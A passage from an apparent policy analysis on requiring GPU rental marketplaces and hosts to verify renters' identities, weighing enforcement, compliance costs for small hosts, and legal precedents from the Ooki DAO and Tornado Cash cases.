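| Where renters would go | Marketplaces in other countries, or their own cards | The next host on the list | Another website or host on the same network |

The company that runs the marketplace is by far the easiest to regulate. Vast, Runpod and Salad are all American, so US law would cover the best-known marketplaces, including their dealings with hosts abroad. They handle sign-up and payment, so they could require an identity document before a rental starts, as MicroDC does.

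Banking history suggests that passing a law isn't enough without enforcement. Egan and Heim recount that US regulators failed to enforce reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply after a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985. An inspector could test a marketplace cheaply by trying to open accounts with bad documents and counting how many the marketplace accepts.

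Some renters would move to a marketplace in a country without a screening law. The government could ask payment card companies to stop serving that marketplace, as governments have done with illegal gambling sites, but this wouldn't stop payments in cryptocurrency. Other renters would buy a GPU, which is often cheaper for steady use.

Requiring independent hosts to screen renters would work badly, because hosts rarely know who their renters are. The 2024 proposal defines a provider as any American who offers computing infrastructure, so it might cover a hobbyist with one spare card. The Commerce Department estimates that an identification programme costs $9,440 to write and at least $6,600 a year to update and certify. An RTX 4090 rented out every hour of the year at the median price would earn its host less than $6,200.

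Hosts could presumably rely on the marketplace's programme, just as the proposal allows American resellers to rely on their supplier's. In practice the duty would fall on the marketplace, and only hosts that rent to customers directly would need their own checks. A law could limit that duty to hosts with, say, 100 GPUs or more, which would exempt a student who lends a machine to a friend.

Screening would be hardest to require on networks such as Akash, because no company approves each rental. Courts have still held similar groups liable. In 2023 a federal court in California ruled by default against Ooki DAO, a group of token holders that ran a trading service through blockchain software. The court treated the group as an association that could break the law, fined it about $640,000 and ordered its website to close. The ruling is a weak precedent because nobody appeared in court to defend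 the group.

Software that nobody can change is harder to target. The US Treasury put Tornado Cash, a service that hides the origin of cryptocurrency, on its sanctions list in 2022. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the Treasury had exceeded its powers, because nobody owned or controlled the service's core programs. Prosecutors had more success against one of its developers, Roman Storm. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but couldn't agree on two more serious charges.

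Regulators have an advantage with GPU networks that they lacked with Tornado Cash, because these networks depend on physical machines that sit in buildings, use electricity and have owners. The larger hosts on Akash are businesses that a government could locate and fine. A law could require them to reject jobs from any account without a signed certificate from an identity-checking company. The host could confirm from the certificate that the company had verified the renter, without having to see or store the renter's identity documents.

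Hosts in other countries could ignore such a law, and so could small domestic hosts that went unnoticed. Akash is too small to absorb many renters leaving the large marketplaces, but it could still serve the few who most wanted to avoid a check, since each might need only one to eight GPUs.
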